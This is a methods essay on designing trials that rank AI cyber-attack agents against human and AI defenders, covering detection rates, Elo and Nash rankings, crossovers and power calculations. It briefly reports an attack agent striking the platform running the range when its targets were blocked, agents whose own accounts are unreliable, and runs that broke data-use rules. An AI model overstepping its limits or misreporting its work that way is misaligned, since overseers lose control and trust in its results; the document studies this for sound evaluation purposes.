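
There is some evidence that AI agents change course, but little that they change their general behaviour. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent broke in through a second web server when another AI agent was defending the first. It may have attacked both servers as it would have anyway and failed on the defended one, since the two shared a flaw and the attacker had used both when the network was undefended. It captured its first flag after 53 and 38 minutes in the two defended runs, compared with 29 minutes without a defender. Even this delay may be chance, because on the larger network the first flag took 26 minutes in one run and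 51 in another, although the defender in both was guarding a machine that the attacker never reached.

The agent's attacks on the platform that ran the range are better evidence, because they came after the defending agents had made its intended targets unreachable. The agent widened its search for a way in, which would tend to make it more conspicuous. But these attacks don't show whether an agent that notices a defender will slow down or choose quieter tools. To find out, a tester would have to look beyond flags and times and compare the agent's behaviour, such as its actions per minute and failed attempts, before and after the defender's first visible move.

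Older simulations suggest that a predictable defender is easier to adapt to. *Strategic Evolution of Adversaries Against Temporal Platform Diversity Active Cyber Defenses* (2014) studied a defender that switches between operating systems so that an attack written for one fails on the other. The attackers evolved, with the more successful ones in each generation shaping the next. They adapted more effectively when the defender used one system in each half of a match than when it switched less predictably. Human players likewise learned most from the predictable Beeline. However, the simulated attackers had many generations to adapt, while an AI agent in a trial may meet a defender only once.

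### From games with novices to professional defenders

In the Beeline experiment, participants with more background in security tended to use Analyze more often (a rank correlation of 0.23) and lose more points (0.27). Both correlations are weak, and participants reported their own background. Prebot and colleagues suggest that the "expert" players concentrated too much on analysis.

The rules of the game may explain why that hurt them. Analyze takes a whole step, during which the attacker moves on and the player can't clean or restore a machine. In a SOC, one analyst can examine a machine while a colleague disconnects another, and the examination often prevents a serious mistake. The game had no ordinary users, and so no harmless activity to mistake for an attack, which made careful checking less useful than it would be at work. Professionals might therefore look worse in such a game than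 they are, and the style that scores best in it may not be best on a real network.

The games also leave out most of what separates responders from hunters. Players had no alert queue to clear, no logs to search and no choice between host and network records. The attackers waited while the players thought, as in the CAGE-2 simulation, so the games can't show whether a fast attacker would overwhelm people who take time to investigate.

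Learning probably carries over to professional defenders. People in many kinds of work adjust to an opponent they meet repeatedly, and professionals have more experience to help them recognise a pattern. They also have more settled routines, which may make them slower to abandon a method. *Recommendations for Model-Driven Paradigms for Integrated Approaches to Cyber Defense* (2017) describes a computer model in which a defender's earlier experience of threats and tolerance for them predict how accurately the defender detects attacks. If so, two analysts with different careers could respond differently to the same agent from the start, but the model covers a simplified detection task.

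The amount the players learned is harder to generalize, because they faced the same attack on the same network seven times in about 45 minutes. Few SOC analysts get such practice, but defenders in a trial might if the testers reset the same range between engagements. AI agents vary their routes from run to run, so defenders should learn more slowly against them than against Beeline. Defenders could still learn an agent's first target if it stayed the same between runs, as it did for the models in Erdem's study.

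The results from the five experienced people on the Swedish range are only a rough check. These people prevented a much larger share of the damage from the wandering attacker than from the direct one, whereas the online players prevented the same share against both. Each experienced person faced only one attacker setting, so Nyberg and colleagues did not test whether experienced defenders would learn to stop the direct attacker with practice. The automated policies on that range could not learn during the evaluation. They always took the same action in the same recorded situation, so they are a useful fixed reference for judging whether an agent's results have changed.

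Aref and colleagues want to repeat their game with randomly assigned SOC analysts or cyber range trainees, and to run longer sessions to see whether the habit of staying with a choice after a win fades with experience. They estimate they would need about 175 people per group to detect a small difference in protection, a number that would be difficult to recruit from working SOCs.

Skilled people can be studied over longer periods, though existing studies concentrate on attackers. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (2025) describes exercises in which researchers repeatedly observe the same human attackers on a realistic cyber range and plant situations meant to trigger known errors of judgement, such as sticking with a plan because of the effort already spent on it. The same method could work for defenders. An agent could switch from noisy to quiet activity halfway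 through an engagement, and researchers could measure how long the defenders took to change what they searched for.

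## How the choice of defenders changes the ranking of agents

A table of detection rates has one number for each pairing of agent and defender. To rank the agents, a tester has to turn each agent's results into a single number, usually an average in which each type of defender counts according to its share of the panel. In the model with two kinds of record, defender N catches agent A 73.1% of the time and agent B 31.1%, and defender H does the reverse. If eight defenders on a panel of ten work like N and two like H, the panel catches the agents at these rates:

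A: 0.8 × 73.1% + 0.2 × 31.1% = 65%

B: 0.8 × 31.1% + 0.2 × 73.1% = 40%

A panel of two defenders like N and eight like H catches A 40% of the time and B 65%. A panel with five of each catches both 52% of the time. The agents and the defenders behave the same way in all three trials, so the agents' ranking depends only on which defenders the tester chose. A tester can easily assemble a lopsided panel by accident. For example, ten analysts from one SOC that monitors only network traffic would probably all work like N.

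The ranking can flip at a split other than half responders and half hunters. In the first invented table of success rates, agent B led by 50 points against the responder and trailed by 30 against the hunter. The agents tie when responders make up 30 ÷ (50 + 30) = 37.5% of the panel, and B leads when their share is higher.

### Elo ratings

Many rankings of competitors use the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that it is also in wide use for language models. Each player has one rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

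chance that player 1 wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating 2 − rating 1) ÷ 400))

After each match, the Elo system moves points from the loser to the winner, and moves more if the win was unexpected. If an agent and a defender are both rated 1,500, the agent's predicted chance of escaping is 50%. With a common setting, an agent that escapes in this match gains 16 points from the defender. Apart from its scale, this is the one-score model from the discussion of style and skill, in which the chance of escape depends only on the defender's skill and the intrusion's difficulty.

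Elo therefore can't represent a crossover. If A and B each meet N and H equally often, the two agents end up with the same rating, and so do the two defenders. The ratings then predict a 52% chance of detection in all four pairings, and each prediction is off by 21 percentage points. On the panel with eight defenders like N, B's rating settles about 180 points above A's, and on the reversed panel, A's settles the same amount above B's. In chess, a player with that lead would win roughly three games out of four.

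More matches do not solve this problem. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever no set of ratings fits all the true win rates, at least two match schedules lead to different final ratings. It also proves that any one schedule that links all the players leads to only one set of final ratings. A tester who keeps the same lopsided schedule will therefore see the ratings settle, and may conclude that they are right.

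The proof uses schedules in which only one chain of matches connects any two players. If N is the only opponent that A and B have in common, B's rating ends up about 310 points above A's, and if H is the only one, A's ends up about 310 points above B's. No chain of matches connected the groups of attackers in the collegiate contest, so Elo could not have compared them.

Elo can also misrank players without a crossover. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives examples in which the players have a consistent order but Elo fails to recover it, because it also requires the gaps between players to be additive.

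### How often real opponents break the pattern

Crossovers do occur in other fields. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, and the second version beat Zen every time, but Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Balduzzi and colleagues fixed this by giving each player extra numbers besides the rating. The same idea works for A and B. Give A and N a style of +1, and B and H a style of −1, and the following formula reproduces all four detection rates:

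log-odds of a catch = 0.10 + 0.90 × agent's style × defender's style

The formula predicts each pairing correctly, but it doesn't rank A against B, since neither is stealthier in general.

Other studies found that the choice of opponents mattered little. *SocialGym* (2026), a tournament of games between language models, recalculated each model's rating against only the top three, the middle four or the bottom three opponents, and the ratings changed little. This is good evidence that opponents' strength has little effect on the ratings, but it would not reveal an effect of style, because each group could contain every style.

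Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, ran two learned defenders on CAGE Challenge 4, a cyber defence simulation that succeeded the smaller CAGE-2. Against the standard attacker, KEEP lost 187 points per episode and H-MARL Expert lost 136. Against an attacker that moved faster and spent more of its effort on disrupting services, they lost 1,116 and 843 respectively. H-MARL Expert did better against both attackers, and the modified attacker did more damage to both defenders, so neither the ranking of defenders nor the ranking of attackers changed. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) also found H-MARL Expert best against all four attackers tested.

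These results show that changing the opponents does not always change the ranking of agents. However, they come from a few programs on one simulator, and the defending programs may differ less from one another than a responder does from a hunter.

### Weighting, reporting by style and single matchups

A tester who suspects a crossover can summarise the results in other ways. Suppose a third agent, E, leaves moderate traces in both kinds of record, so that N and H each catch it 45% of the time. The stealthiest agent then depends on the summary:

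| Summary of detection rates | A | B | E | Stealthiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight defenders like N, two like H | 65% | 40% | 45% | B |
| Five of each | 52% | 52% | 45% | E |
| Agent's best matchup | 31% | 31% | 45% | A and B |
| Agent's worst matchup | 73% | 73% | 45% | E |

Testers can weight defenders by how common their style is in the organisations of concern. If 70% of the hospitals in a country had defenders like H, A's weighted rate would be 44% and B's 61%, whatever the make-up of the panel. The panel only needs enough defenders of each style to measure the rates, and testers can apply the weights afterwards.

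Nobody has good figures for these weights, but rough ones may be enough. Among respondents to the Devo survey who found incidents mainly through either alerts or proactive investigation, 59% relied on alerts. The agents in the first invented table tie at 37.5%, so B would rank first there even if the survey were off by 20 points. Organisations where nobody is watching catch no agents, so including them shrinks the gaps in detection rates without changing the ranking.

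A tester can also report the results for each style and leave the weighting to the reader. A bank that knows its defenders work like N can then read only the N column. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) similarly lets the ranking of language models vary by subject, and finds that the leading reasoning models do better in mathematics. However, each number is less certain because it rests on fewer engagements.

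Reporting results by defender style at least requires testers to describe the defenders. Published comparisons often don't describe the opponents they used. Rice and colleagues checked five published tables that compared results on CAGE Challenge 4. Comparing numbers across tables requires details such as which attacker was used, and none of the five tables gave all of them.

An agent's best and worst matchups show only how well it does against the defenders who suit it most and least. Either result may depend on a single unusual defender. If one defender on the panel never opens a log, for example, every agent's best matchup has a detection rate of zero, and all agents tie on that measure.

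### Game-theoretic weighting

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which chooses the weights without a survey. It uses a game in which one player picks agents to avoid detection and the other picks defenders to catch them. If the second player always picked N, the first would always pick B, and the second would then do better with H. At the Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing their choice alone, both players split their picks evenly between their two options. An agent's Nash average is its result against this mix of defenders. Both A and B score 52%.

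The method's main advantage is that copies don't affect its results. On the panel with eight defenders like N and two like H, each group gets half of the total weight, so A and B still tie. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players of 54 Atari video games, the human player tied with the best programs. They concluded that the usual average favoured the programs because the collection contained too many games that suited them.

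Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, raise three objections:

- **Scores have to be comparable.** Detection rates are, but points for damage on two different ranges may not be.
- **Few tests count.** With eight programs and 54 Atari games, the equilibrium put all its weight on four games. On AgentBench, a test of language models, it used two tasks out of eight and gave 86.5% of the weight to the only task on which GPT-4 was not first.
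- **The weights depend on which agents take part.** After Lanctot and colleagues added a human and a random player to the Atari data, the equilibrium again used four games, only one of which was the same.

The last objection is serious for a defended trial. Suppose the tester adds the agent from the earlier model that leaves weak traces everywhere. N catches it 13% of the time and H catches it 20% of the time. It is stealthier than A, B and E against either defender, so the person picking agents always picks it, and the person picking defenders then always picks H. A's Nash average falls from 52% to 31% and B's rises to 73%. A now ranks far ahead of B, although neither agent has changed.

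Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that users of their method can't control the weights and that a small change in the data can change the equilibrium abruptly. *Game Arena* (2026) tries to avoid a similar problem when it ranks language models at Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. A Nash equilibrium could put all its weight on a single role, making it sensitive to chance results in that role, so *Game Arena* uses a looser kind of equilibrium and picks the version that spreads the weight over as many models and roles as possible.

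Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deviation Ratings* that with more than two players, spreading the weight in this way can let copies affect the ratings again. Their method avoids this, and it also works when one side's loss is not the other side's gain. This is often the case in cyber defence, where a defender who shuts down a server loses the service it provided but gives the attacker nothing.

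Lanctot and colleagues recommend voting, in which each defender ranks the agents and the tester combines the rankings like ballots. Voting works without comparable scores, but it ignores the size of the differences between agents. Suppose six defenders catch A two points more often than B, and four catch B 40 points more often than A. B wins the vote, although on average the panel catches B about 15 points more often. The result also still depends on the choice of defenders, because ten defenders like N would all vote for B. Lanctot and colleagues accept this dependence deliberately, because they want the evaluator to decide how much each test should count.

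### What a full table costs

Each of these summaries needs a table of detection rates for many pairings of attacker and defender. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) describes how researchers build such tables for simulated networks. They start with a few attacking and defending programs and run the simulator several times for every pairing. They then solve for an equilibrium, train a new attacker and a new defender to do well against it, add both to the table and repeat.

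Solving the table takes milliseconds, but filling it is slow because every attacker has to be run against every defender. A table of 21 attackers and 21 defenders has 441 cells, which takes 1,764 runs at four runs per cell. Lanier and colleagues simulate only the cells that are likely to affect the equilibrium and predict the others. In one test, where each side grew from three to 14 programs, their method took 256 runs instead of the 784 needed to fill the whole table. On one of the two games in that test, the resulting equilibrium was about as good as the one from the full table, and on the other it was clearly worse.

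The saving depends on how many programs carry weight in the equilibrium. To be sure that the predicted cells cannot affect the result, researchers have to measure this many:

cells needed = D × a + A × d − a × d

D and A are the numbers of defenders and attackers, and d and a are the numbers of each that carry weight. With 21 defenders and 21 attackers, 80 cells are enough if two of each carry weight, but 360 are needed if 12 of each do.

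A trial with human defenders takes far more time per cell. Four agents against ten defenders make 40 cells, and four eight-hour engagements in each would take 1,280 hours of defenders' time. If only two agents and three defenders had nonzero weight, the formula would require 26 cells and save 448 hours. But the tester would have to guess in advance which ones have nonzero weight, and no one could recalculate the ranking for a different mix of defenders without the missing cells. People also learn between engagements, unlike fixed programs.

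### Typical risk and chosen targets

An average over defender styles describes the expected result for an attacker who doesn't know who is defending, or who attacks everyone at once. It suits an insurer estimating losses across many clients, or a government estimating how many of a thousand attacked companies would notice. The weights should reflect how often each style of defender is attacked, which may differ from how common that style is.

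The argument for ranking agents by their best matchup is that attackers choose their targets. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker, probably one person or a small group, who used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. When the attacker met stronger defences, they moved on to easier targets. In their notes on one victim, they described its key systems as well protected.

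This attacker chose targets with exposed login pages and weak passwords, so the case doesn't show that attackers can recognise a defender's style or choose an agent to match it. But an attacker may not need to recognise it. Suppose half of all organisations have defenders like N and half like H, and an attacker uses agent A against all of them. The defenders catch it 52% of the time, and 72% of the organisations that miss it have defenders like H. If the attacker returns only to those that missed it, and each attempt is independent of the last, the detection rate falls to 43%. Agent E's rate stays at 45% in both rounds. E is therefore stealthier on average, but A becomes the better tool for an attacker who avoids organisations that caught them before.

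An attacker who had both A and B and knew each target's style could keep detection at 31% against every target, well below E's rate. No ranking of single agents would show this danger, because A and B both rank below E on an equal panel.

Ranking agents only by their best matchup, meaning their lowest detection rate against any defender, has several problems. That rate tends to fall as testers add defenders, partly by luck, so it is not comparable between agents that met panels of different sizes. A spy who wants one particular company's files cannot pick an easier victim, so only the results against that company's defenders matter. Finding a weak defender by trial and error is also risky for attackers, since a defender who catches an agent may block its tools elsewhere.

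When attempts take little effort and targets are plentiful, as they were for the attacker AWS described, an agent's best matchup should still count for more than its average in judging how dangerous it is. Testers can make the best-matchup figure less fragile by taking the lowest rate across groups of competent defenders with the same style, instead of across individual defenders. For agents A, B and E, they would report 31%, 31% and 45% beside the average, along with the number of defenders of each style on the panel.

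## Trial design and the number of defenders needed

A tester who reports a detection rate for each defender style needs to recruit enough defenders of each style that chance does not determine the ranking. The number needed depends on how much results vary between engagements and what causes the variation.

### Five parts of a result

Suppose a tester scores each engagement from 0 to 1, according to how much of the route to its goal the agent completed. The score is the sum of five parts:

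score = overall mean + agent + defender + pairing + noise

In an invented engagement, agent A scores 0.70:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 0.50 | The average over all agents and defenders |
| Agent | +0.05 | A gets further than the average agent does |
| Defender | +0.10 | This defender lets agents get further than the average defender does |
| Pairing | −0.08 | This defender does better against A than the first three parts predict |
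| Noise | +0.13 | Whatever would change if the same two met again, such as A's choice of route |

The pairing part includes any effect of style, along with anything else specific to the two opponents, such as the defender having once run the mail server that A always attacks first. If hunters mostly have negative pairing parts with A and responders mostly have positive ones, style matters. If both groups have mixed signs, the differences come from individual defenders and not from their style.

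With one run per pairing, the tester can see that A scored 0.05 more than the first three parts predict, but can't tell how much of that comes from the pairing and how much is noise. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, a guide for psychologists, that researchers can estimate every part only if they observe the same combination more than once.

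Noise can be large even without a human opponent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that a coding agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between identical runs, even though each rate was an average over many tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran six pairings of coding agent and model 52 times each on a single task. When they compared two pairings using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that separating the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Results against a live defender probably vary at least as much, since the defender's choices also differ between runs.

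### The error in the gap between two agents

If agents A and B meet the same defender, the overall mean and the defender part appear in both scores and cancel when the tester subtracts one from the other. The pairing and noise parts remain, one of each per agent, and their variances (squared standard deviations) add up. Running each pairing m times averages out some of the noise, and using D defenders averages out everything that is left:

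variance of the gap = (2 × pairing variance + 2 × noise variance ÷ m) ÷ D

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured gap and the true gap. The table assumes ten defenders and standard deviations of 0.10 for pairing and 0.30 for noise.

| Runs of each pairing | Variance of the gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.02 + 0.18) ÷ 10 = 0.020 | 0.14 |
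| 4 | (0.02 + 0.045) ÷ 10 = 0.0065 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 0.02 ÷ 10 = 0.002 | 0.045 |

A true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors wide for a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. That is 40 points with one run per pairing and 23 points with four. Even with unlimited runs, a trial with these ten people could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about 13 points, because extra runs measure their individual quirks more precisely but give no information about other defenders.

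A trial with few defenders may rank attack agents reliably against those defenders but unreliably against others. Rankings of AI agents on benchmarks without defenders have a similar limit. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks on which testers had run the same models in several harnesses. It calculated reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for particular combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for models regardless of harness. An infinite number of tasks would have raised the figures for models by less than 0.1.

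If each agent meets its own D defenders, the defender parts no longer cancel, and the variance of the gap grows by 2 × defender variance ÷ D. Suppose the defender part has a standard deviation of 0.15, and a tester has ten defenders and 80 engagements. The standard error of the gap is 0.08 if every defender meets each agent four times, and 0.13 if five defenders meet only A and the other five meet only B, eight times each. Judd and colleagues therefore advise researchers to put each participant in every condition wherever that is practical.

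The tester also has to decide whether to use the 80 engagements for more people or more runs per person. The noise term stays the same either way, but the pairing term shrinks with more people. The standard error is 0.092 with five defenders, 0.081 with ten, 0.074 with 20 and 0.071 with 40. Forty people would each play only once against each agent, so the tester could not separate pairing from noise, and all 40 would need training on the range. Twenty defenders with two runs per pairing is a sensible compromise. Hardy and colleagues likewise found that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability of a ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75.

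The number of agents also limits some conclusions. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) shows that when a sample of people responds to a small sample of stimuli, adding people raises power only up to a ceiling, which can be low. Testing agents A and B is enough to find out whether A beats B, but a claim that hunters catch AI attack agents in general more often than responders do requires a varied set of agents, and adding hunters can't make up for having tested only two.

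### Why an interaction needs far more data

To measure an interaction, the tester splits the engagements by style, calculates the gap between the agents in each half, and subtracts one gap from the other. Each gap uses only half the data, and the difference includes the errors in both. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows that the interaction has twice the standard error of the average gap. Halving a standard error takes four times as much data, so an interaction as large as the average gap requires four times as many engagements to measure as the average gap does, and an interaction half as large requires 16 times as many.

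Suppose the outcome is simply whether the defender caught the agent, with rates near 50%, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The number of engagements for 80% power is then:

engagements = (5.6 ÷ interaction)²

| Gap against responders | Gap against hunters | Interaction | Engagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20 points the other way | 40 points | 196 |
| 20 points | None | 20 points | 784 |
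| 25 points | 15 points the same way | 10 points | 3,136 |

About 200 engagements are thus enough to detect a crossover of 20 points each way, the same number needed to detect a steady 20-point gap between the agents. A crossover is the easiest interaction to detect because the two gaps add up instead of partly cancelling. In the last row, 200 engagements give 80% power to detect the average gap of 20 points but only 10% power to detect the interaction. Gelman calculates that the few significant estimates of an interaction of this kind exaggerate it more than threefold on average.

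A trial that varies agents, styles and tool sets at once needs far more defenders. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, a simple comparison needs 100 participants, testing whether a second factor makes the effect disappear needs 400, and testing whether a third factor removes that interaction needs 1,600.

The figure of 200 assumes that nearly every engagement brings in a new defender. In a real trial the same people defend repeatedly, and their individual pairing parts add to the error. With D defenders of each style, the variance of the interaction is twice the variance of the gap in the earlier formula. If pairing parts have a standard deviation of 0.10 among defenders of the same style, a 40-point interaction takes about this many engagements for 80% power:

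| Defenders of each style | Runs per agent for each defender | Total engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 240 |
| 10 | 6 | 240 |
| 5 | 16 | 320 |
| 2 | 1,225 | 9,800 |

A realistic target for a large crossover is therefore 10 to 20 defenders of each style. With ten of each and eight-hour engagements, every defender would spend 12 working days on the range, for a total of 1,920 defender-hours. Two-hour engagements, like those on the Swedish range, would cut the total to 480 but leave hunters little time to hunt.

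These numbers depend heavily on the assumed pairing variation. If its standard deviation is 0.20 instead of 0.10, a trial with ten defenders per style requires 23 runs per agent from each defender, or 920 engagements. Panels of five or fewer also need more engagements than the table gives, because the tester has to estimate the variation from so few people. A pilot in which a handful of defenders repeat each pairing can roughly estimate both standard deviations before the tester chooses a panel size.

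### Testing for a reversal

A significant interaction does not prove that the ranking reverses. Gail and Simon (1985) devised the standard test for reversals, for clinical trials in which one treatment may be better for some patients and worse for others. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) explains that, with two groups, the test detects a reversal only if the differences between treatments have opposite signs and both are statistically significant.

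The tester divides each gap by its standard error and keeps the smaller absolute value. The p-value is half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds the square of that value. For a p-value below 5%, each gap must be at least 1.645 times its standard error in size.

In an invented trial with 50 engagements per cell, the defenders catch the agents at these rates:

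| | Agent A caught | Agent B caught | Gap | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responders | 32 of 50 | 20 of 50 | +24 points | 2.5 |
| Hunters | 23 of 50 | 30 of 50 | −14 points | −1.4 |

The interaction is 38 points and significant (p = 0.006). The test for a reversal gives p = 0.08, because the gap among hunters could be due to chance. The tester can conclude that defender style changes the size of the gap between the agents, but not that B is easier for hunters to catch.

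Both gaps have to pass the test, so detecting a true reversal of 20 points each way with 80% power takes about 400 engagements. With 200, the test would miss the reversal more than half the time, so a failed test is weak evidence that the order is stable. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistical software SAS, describes a version of the test for differences between rates in any number of groups, such as detection rates for four styles. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes the usual tests for reversals as biased and not very powerful, and lists several proposed improvements.

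Testers also often compare the significance of two gaps instead of their sizes. If B's lead over A is significant among responders but not among hunters, that doesn't show that style matters, because the leads could be 20 and 17 points, just either side of the threshold. Data Colada lists this reasoning among the likely causes of published interactions that were never shown to exist. The related claim that hunters see no difference between two agents is even harder to support, because no amount of data can show that a gap is exactly zero. Hudson and Shojaie suggest testing instead whether one gap is many times larger than the other.

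### What a change of scale can remove

Suppose agent A reaches its goal in 50% of engagements against responders and agent B in 80%, while against hunters A succeeds in 10% and B in 31%. B's lead is 30 points against responders and 21 against hunters, an interaction of 9 points. But B's odds of success (successes divided by failures) are about four times A's against both types of defender, so there is almost no interaction on a log-odds scale. Both scales are valid, so the data don't determine whether B's advantage is smaller against hunters or whether hunters make success harder for both agents.

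Changing to another scale that preserves order can't remove a crossover. In the first invented table, any such scale must keep B's 80% above A's 30% against the responder, and A's 70% above B's 40% against the hunter. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, credit the psychologist Geoff Loftus with pointing this out to his field in 1978, and found that most psychologists were still unaware of it.

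The problem is common in practice. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, examined 188 significant interactions in which a genetic score appeared to affect men and women differently. Taking logarithms of the measurements made 23% of these non-significant, and 46% lost significance on at least one scale from a wider family. These included an apparent sex difference in genetic effects on height.

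An interaction between agent and defender style that no change of scale can remove may reverse the order of the defenders instead of the agents. If agent A succeeds in 30% of engagements against responders and 40% against hunters, and agent B succeeds in 60% and 50%, then responders do better against A and hunters do better against B, but B leads against both. To learn whether defender style changes the agents' ranking, the tester has to check whether the order of the agents reverses.

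The rule also protects rates and medians but not every average. Suppose agent A stays hidden for 1, 1 and 10 hours in three engagements and B for 3 hours each time. A averages 4 hours and B averages 3, so A ranks as stealthier. If the tester takes the logarithm of each time before averaging, the averages convert back to about 2.2 hours for A and 3 for B, and B ranks as stealthier because A's one long engagement counts for less. Testers should therefore choose the outcome measure and its scale before the trial begins.

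### Recording style before the trial

Defenders may adapt to the agent they face, so a tester has to measure their style before they meet any agent in the trial. A neutral attack works best for this. It should leave traces in both host and network records and include some steps that set off alerts and some that don't, so that neither style has an advantage. It should not resemble any agent in the trial, since that would give every defender practice against that agent.

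Testers can record one such intrusion and replay its logs to every defender, so they all see the same evidence. But a recording doesn't react when a defender disconnects a machine, so testers need a live attack to measure how soon a defender contains an intruder and what the defender does next.

One session is too short to classify most defenders. If a defender begins 3 of 12 investigations without an alert, the estimated share is 25%, with a standard error of about 13 points. Three sessions of that length would reduce the standard error to about seven points. Wrong labels make the interaction look smaller. If the tester mislabels one in five responders as hunters and one in five hunters as responders, an interaction of 40 points appears to be 24, and the trial needs 544 engagements instead of 196.

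A tester can reduce such errors by recruiting only defenders with pronounced styles. This also makes the interaction larger and easier to find. But the result then applies only to defenders like these, and a panel of ordinary analysts, many of whom mix methods, would show a weaker effect.

### Learning, fresh networks and expectations

Defenders who meet both agents learn from the first engagement. If everyone meets A first and improves by 10 points in the second, B will look 10 points easier to catch. The tester can cancel this effect by having half the defenders of each style meet B first. The split must hold within each style because, even if the whole panel is balanced, learning will look like an interaction between style and agent if most responders start with A and most hunters start with B. With four agents, four orders are enough for each agent to appear once in every position.

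Balancing the order in which defenders meet two agents does not remove order effects if defenders learn more from one agent than from the other. Suppose meeting A first raises a defender's later catch rate against B by 10 points, while meeting B first raises the later catch rate against A by only 2. Half of each agent's engagements are with defenders who have already met the other agent, so B's average catch rate rises by 5 points and A's by 1, and the measured gap is off by 4 points. Tripling the number of defenders would not reduce this error. The tester can detect it by comparing first engagements with later ones, and can then use only the first engagements, but then different defenders meet different agents.

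Each engagement also needs a network the defender has not seen before. A defender who already knows where the domain controller is and which alerts are harmless will do better in the second engagement regardless of the agent. Changing names and addresses is easy but leaves the routes the same, while changing the routes may make one network harder than another. Nyberg and colleagues made a mild change before each engagement by removing randomly chosen machines from a list of three that included the print server. For larger changes, testers can run every agent on each version without a defender to check that the versions are about equally hard, and then use each version equally often for each agent so that none gets credit for facing only the easy network.

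Defenders should not know whether the intruder is an AI agent or a person. Someone who expects an AI may watch for rapid scans and search scripts for machine-written notes, which helps against a noisy agent but wastes time against a quiet one. The tester can tell defenders that the intruder may be a person, a program or nobody, and make that true by including a few engagements of each kind. The engagements without an intruder also show how often defenders accuse an innocent user. If one engagement in five has no intruder, a trial that needs 240 attacks requires 300 engagements.

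Some defenders will still guess correctly whether they are facing an AI. This is not a flaw in the trial if they based the guess on traces that a real intrusion would leave. Testers should ask defenders for their guess at the end of each engagement and check whether those who recognised an AI did better or worse against particular agents.

### Tools, teams and the agent's own log

If the responders in a trial use endpoint alerts and the hunters use network records, any difference between the groups may come from their tools rather than their styles. The simplest remedy is to give everybody the same tools and records, with enough practice that nobody is learning the software during an engagement. The conclusion then applies only to how people work with that set of tools and records. A hunter who relies on a search tool that is missing from the range may fall back on answering alerts, in which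 case the trial no longer tests the hunting style.

Testers can instead cross tools with style, so that both responders and hunters work with each set of tools and the effects of tools and style can be measured separately. Testing whether the crossover depends on the tools is a three-way question, the kind that needs 1,600 participants in Data Colada's example, so most testers will have to use one set of tools and report which one.

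A team that works together counts as one defender, whatever its size, because its analysts share alerts and conclusions and their results are therefore not independent. Suppose 40 analysts form eight teams and each team meets both agents once. With the earlier standard deviations, the standard error of the gap is 0.16. A tester who treated the analysts as 40 separate defenders would calculate 0.07 and report a 20-point gap as clearly significant, although chance could easily produce it. Judd and colleagues show that adding members to existing groups raises power only up to a ceiling, while adding groups has no such limit. Forty analysts are therefore more informative as 20 pairs than as eight teams of five, if a pair can do the job.

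To score a trial, the tester needs a record of the agent's actions taken from the range itself, because the agent's own account is unreliable and the defenders' reports cover only what they noticed. The range's log gives the start time for measuring time to detection, and shows whether a machine reported as compromised really was and which alerts nobody opened. It also reveals runs in which the agent did something the tester didn't intend. In the study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten of 312 runs broke the rules about which data the agents could use, including the seven with the highest scores. An agent that gets past a blue team by attacking the platform that runs the range would likewise rank first for the wrong reason.

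The log should include the model version and the date. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the names and versions of everything they could, but note that the company hosting a model can change the system behind it at any time. A trial with human defenders may last for months. If the tester runs all of agent A's engagements in spring and all of B's in autumn, an unannounced update could look like a difference between the agents. Alternating the agents throughout the trial spreads any change over both.

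### AI defenders as a cheap substitute

An AI defender told to answer alerts, or to hunt without them, could replace much of this human effort. In the AI-against-AI matches run by Balassone and colleagues, model use cost $112 for one team and $82 for the other, or about $8 per 15-minute match for both teams together. If cost grew in proportion to time, an eight-hour match would cost about $270, which is less than paying people but still a considerable expense.

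A model that substitutes for a human defender has some advantages that no person has. The same model can play a responder in one engagement and a hunter in the next, which keeps its knowledge roughly constant while the style changes. If the tester clears the model's memory between engagements, it learns nothing from earlier ones, so their order no longer matters. The model can also defend the same network a thousand times.

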